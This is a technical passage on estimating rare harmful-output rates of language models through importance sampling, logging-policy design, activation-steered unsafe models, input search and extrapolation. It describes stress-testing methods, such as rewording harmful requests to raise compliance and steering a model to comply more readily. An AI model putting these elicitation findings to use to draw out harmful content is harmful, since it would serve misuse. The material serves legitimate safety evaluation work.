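One record from the ideal policy would be enough, but the evaluator would need to know r to calculate its weight. Generating the record is just as hard, because the policy would have to favour each token according to the chance that the finished output will be harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that calculating this chance means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Before the first token, the chance is the harm rate itself, which the evaluator is trying to estimate.

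The ideal policy also gives an upper limit of 1, the worst possible. Its weights average r, so the uncovered mass is 1 − r, and adding this to the estimate of r gives 1. The uncovered outputs are all harmless, but the log contains no evidence of that.

An evaluator may know roughly which kinds of output are harmful but be unable to identify each harmful output. For this case, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that the best logging probability for an action is proportional to its target probability times the square root of its average score. If every action always scores 0 or always scores 1, this rule gives the ideal policy above. The table applies the rule to the example, treating each class as one action.

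| Class | Target probability | Best logging probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.799 | 0.515 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.407 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.046 | 0.011 |

About 27,000 records from this policy would give as precise an estimate as 200,000 fresh outputs from the target policy, but the evaluator would need to know the harm rate within each class. If they believed that class D was harmless, the rule would assign it no records. When the evaluator has only noisy estimates of the scores, the paper recommends moving them towards their average, and moving them further when they are noisier. If the evaluator knows nothing about the scores, the policy with the lowest worst-case error is the target policy itself, which amounts to direct counting.

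The paper also proves that its best logging policy earns at least as much reward as the target policy while it collects data. This benefits a music service, but when the reward measures harm, it means that the logging policy is more dangerous than the model under test. In the example, 1.2% of the logging policy's outputs would be severely harmful, about 70 times the target policy's rate, so the evaluator should generate them privately.

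### When leaving an action out lowers the error

An action with a tiny logging probability has a huge weight, and a designer can sometimes reduce the mean squared error by never logging it. *Logging Policy Design* gives a condition under which including an action should lower the error instead. Its logging probability must exceed

1 / (μ × (m + 1))

where μ is the action's average score and m is the expected number of records with that prompt. When m is large, the log should contain about one harmful record from the action, which is also the point at which zeroing a class stops lowering the error.

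If class C is an action available on every prompt, m is 200,000 and the threshold is 0.00005, five times the action's actual logging probability. An action below the threshold is not necessarily better left out. In the example, the mean squared error is almost the same with or without class C, because class D is already missing and leaving out both makes the bias larger. If each prompt appears only once, as in many chat logs, the threshold is 1/(2μ), so even an output that is always harmful would need a logging probability above one half.

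The proof keeps the other actions' logging probabilities fixed, although adding a new action must lower some of them. This hardly matters for rare outputs, but for common ones the error can rise even when the condition is met. Suppose there is one record and two actions that always score 1, and the target policy chooses the first action 90% of the time. Logging only the first action gives a mean squared error of 0.01. Moving 60% of the logging probability to the second action satisfies the condition but raises the error to about 1.04.

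Leaving some actions out of the logging can reduce worst-case error, as in the paper's example with one prompt, ten actions and one record. Choosing the action at random has a worst-case mean squared error of 9. Always logging the same action lowers this to 1, even though it collects no information about the other nine.

When harm is rare, an estimate made without any data can also have a low error. In the example, collecting no records and reporting a harm rate of zero would give a root mean squared error of 0.000178, not much worse than the 0.00015 from the 200,000-record log.

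The paper's simulations also suggest that covering every action need not add much error. With 100,000 actions and 1,000 records, the best policy that logged only the most promising actions had a mean squared error of 0.000039. A policy that could log any action, with probability proportional to a power of its predicted score, had an error of 0.00005. With 100,000 records, the two errors were practically equal.

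### Mixing in the target policy

An evaluator can guarantee coverage by drawing a fixed share of whole outputs from the target policy. Suppose that each output has a 10% chance of coming from the target policy and a 90% chance of coming from an unsafe model, which gives it probability u(y):

1. The logging probability is q(y) = 0.1 × p(y) + 0.9 × u(y).
2. Since u(y) cannot be negative, q(y) is at least 0.1 × p(y).
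3. The weight p(y) / q(y) is therefore at most 10.

For any cap above 10, the unexplored region is empty and the uncovered mass is zero. The evaluator knows this from the design, so the upper limit needs no margin for sampling error in the average weight. The weights must use the combined probability q(y) for every record, whichever model generated it, so the evaluator must run both models on every text.

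The target policy's share of the records limits the strength of the guarantee. If none of n records is harmful, the 95% upper limit is 30/n, the same as the evaluator would get by grading only the n/10 outputs from the target policy.

The next table shows what the mixture adds for 200,000 records, assuming the unsafe model is 100 times as likely as the target policy to produce the harmful outputs in classes A, B and C. For class D's harmful outputs, the table covers two cases, one where the unsafe model never produces them and one where it is also 100 times as likely to produce them.

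| Logging policy | Expected estimate, class D missed | Standard error, class D missed | Standard error, class D reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model alone | 0.000078 | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| 10% target, 90% unsafe | 0.000178 | 0.00007 | 0.000003 |
| Target policy alone | 0.000178 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

The unsafe model alone gives the most precise estimate, but if it misses class D, the estimate is less than half the true rate. In that case, the mixture has a large standard error because it relies on about two harmful class D records with a weight of 10. If the unsafe model does reach class D, the mixture adds only about 5% to the standard error.

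Mixing token by token gives a much weaker guarantee. If the target policy supplies a share α of every token's probability, the maximum weight for an output of T tokens is (1/α)ᵀ. Even with a 90% share, that maximum is about 38,000 for 100 tokens. Typical weights are much lower, but a guaranteed interval has to use the maximum. The evaluator can reduce the maximum by mixing only the first few tokens and letting the target policy write the rest. If the target policy has a 50% share for the first five tokens and writes alone after that, no weight can exceed 32.

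### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues presented the main test of this approach for language models at ICML 2026. They create an unsafe version of the target model by activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals as it generates text. They bring this version closer to the target by mixing the two token by token and switching to the target after a chosen number of tokens.

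Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but also makes them less like the target's own harmful outputs. To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method:

1. Generate outputs with many randomly chosen settings, and grade them.
2. Weight each harmful output by its probability under the target relative to the model that generated it.
3. For every candidate setting, calculate the weighted average of the logarithm of the probability it gives to these harmful outputs.
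4. Choose the setting with the highest average, which is the closest available match to the ideal logging policy.

One setting was selected using 10% of the 313 harmful queries and then applied to all 313. A harmful output that none of the candidate settings produced could not influence the choice.

The researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 steered outputs with a reference from 10,000 ordinary outputs for each query and each of the five models. The estimates generally agreed with the references, and they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It could estimate rates of around 0.0001 from 500 outputs. In a second test, on sycophancy and hallucination, the method was at least as accurate as direct counting at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

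The references are imprecise at the lowest rates. At a rate of 0.0001, a reference of 10,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average, and the exact 95% interval for a single event is 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that low references are unreliable and give a rate of 0.001 as an example. The paper prints the upper end of that interval as 0.00018, but it should be 0.0018.

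The comparison also excludes queries for which the reference is zero. By the paper's counts from repeated sampling, this removes about 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B, 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The excluded queries are those with the rarest harm, where an evaluator would most want to know whether the method works. The exclusion also biases the remaining references upward. If a query's true rate is 0.00001, it stays in the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its reference is then at least ten times too high.

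Yang and colleagues object that the method needs harmful examples, which may themselves be rare, and that it relies on a model as the judge. Finding examples is less of a problem for ordinary misuse, because the steered versions produce many harmful outputs, but it would be more of a problem for a behaviour that steering did not bring out. Yang and colleagues tested their own method on more than 300 events whose probabilities had been calculated independently, some as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events rarer than one in ten million. The tests used small models and events chosen because their true probabilities could be checked, such as the presence of certain tokens.

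Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model, without a second model. They repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. This should help most when unfinished outputs give some early sign that they will become harmful.

### Estimates of zero and five in a trillion

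Some of Angell and colleagues' estimates are far too low for their references to confirm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated harm rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording the request raised the estimates to 0.0015 and 0.14.

With 1,000 outputs, an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means that the weights of all the harmful outputs add up to 5 × 10⁻⁹, so each of these outputs was at least 200 million times as likely under the steered model as under Phi-4. Phi-4 would therefore almost never write those particular texts, but it might still write other harmful texts that the steered model rarely produces. For example, one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B warns that making fake documents is illegal before explaining how to do it. A steered model might leave out such warnings and so rarely produce answers of this kind.

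An upper limit would separate these possibilities, but Angell and colleagues do not give one for harm that the steered model misses. If 10,000 ordinary outputs contained no harmful ones, the 3/n rule would give a 95% limit of 0.0003, which is 60 million times the estimate for Phi-4. A mixture that draws 10% of its outputs from the target would need 100,000 outputs to reach the same limit. The evaluator could justify a much lower limit only by assuming that the steered model produces every harmful output far more often than the target does.

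The high estimates are better supported because Angell and colleagues checked them by sampling directly from the models. They had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, then tested the versions with the highest estimates. With 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewrite.

High estimates also matter more for the overall harm rate. If one of 26 equally common wordings has a rate of 0.14, the average is at least 0.005, even if the other 25 are safe. Confusing a rate of zero with one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording makes no practical difference to this average, but missing the harmful rewrite would.

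The researchers also used their estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. They divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new kinds of request.

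### Searching over inputs

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) put the randomness in the prompt. The model always chose its most probable next token, and they estimated how often a random input would make it choose a particular one. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input. The target tokens had true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to find most of these events by direct counting.

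They compared four methods:

- Two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token and reweight them. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other changes the input step by step so that it can find combinations of tokens.
- Two extrapolation methods fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculate how often the fitted distribution would produce the token.

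Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than either extrapolation method. The position-by-position search did better on smaller models and the step-by-step search on larger ones. The simpler extrapolation method was barely more accurate than using the same well-chosen estimate for every token.

The methods often returned zero, which has an infinite penalty under the error measure, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true rates of other tokens before scoring them. An evaluator of severe harm could not make this correction, because they have no such collection of known rates. The reference rates for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

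*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, explains why the centre remains interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no example, however common the event is among inputs the search didn't reach. In an extreme case, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a given result is then infeasible, but treating the results as random gives a good estimate of that result's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that searches for rare events among a model's activations.

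Wu and Hilton's inputs were sequences of independently chosen tokens, so their results say little about real users' prompts.

### Extrapolating from interpolated models

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from an assumed trend instead of reweighting. They blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version that seldom refuses, in different proportions, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only blends that comply less than half the time, and extend it to the original model to estimate that model's compliance rate.

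This avoids multiplying hundreds of token ratios, which can give long outputs extreme weights. It also works for any pass-or-fail test, including tests of conversations with several turns. However, the estimate depends on the line staying straight where there are no measurements, and more outputs from the blends would not correct a wrong trend. If the original model had a harmful behaviour that the less safe version lacked, the line could miss it altogether.

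Small errors also grow as the line extends. Suppose a blend halfway to the original model complies 30% of the time, and a blend 70% of the way there complies once in 100 attempts. A line through these two points predicts a rate of 0.00006 for the original model. If the second blend had complied twice, the prediction would be 0.00034, more than five times as high. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by using more than two blends where they can.

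The evidence for this method covers how well it ranks requests, but not how accurately it estimates their compliance rates. The test used requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts, and measured how well the method identified those with which the model complied at least once in 100,000. The method matched direct counting while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. The score, AUROC, depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

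Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe model without mixing, switching or tuned settings, so it does not show that extrapolation beats the method of Angell and colleagues. The researchers tested only one model and warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere. Extrapolation could help an evaluator choose which requests to sample more heavily, but it cannot give an upper limit without a justified bound on the error in the trend.

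### What to store now

A log collected for one target policy may work poorly for another. With a 10% mixture, no weight exceeds 10 for the intended model. If a later model is 50 times as likely as the intended model to produce some output, that output's weight could be as high as 500. To prepare for several possible models, *Logging Policy Design* replaces the target probability in its formula with the square root of the average squared probability. For an output that one of two equally likely future models produces 10% of the time and the other never produces, this gives 0.07 instead of the plain average of 0.05. The formula therefore gives extra probability to outputs that only some of the models are likely to produce.

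Inherited logs still have an advantage over chosen sampling because they contain real users' prompts. An evaluator can combine the two by taking prompts from the log and generating new outputs for them. But steering requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators often cannot use it.

Other analysts will later work from the records collected today, and they will need some information that is easy to save now but hard to reconstruct afterward.

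| Item | What to store | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, the tokeniser and any system prompt, in a form that someone can still run | Calculating the old model's probability of a new output |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-k and top-p limits, and maximum length | Identifying outputs that the old model could not produce |
| Token probabilities | The tokens themselves, with the probability of each one at the moment of sampling | Avoiding the errors that arise from recomputing probabilities |
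| Selection rule | How prompts and models were matched, and each record's chance of being kept and graded | Correcting for records that are missing by design |

For a mixture, the evaluator should also store the share of outputs drawn from each model and both models' probabilities for every output. At four bytes per token, the probabilities for 200,000 outputs of 500 tokens take only about 400 megabytes for each model.

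Evaluators can easily overlook the selection rule because a different team may have set it. Suppose a company keeps every record that its safety filter flags and a random 1% of the others. If the filter flags exactly the four harmful records in the example log, about 2,000 records remain and the apparent harm rate is 0.2%, a hundred times the logging policy's true rate. Even perfect token probabilities would not correct this error, but an evaluator who knows the rule can correct it by dividing each record's weight by its chance of being kept and averaging over the original 200,000 outputs.
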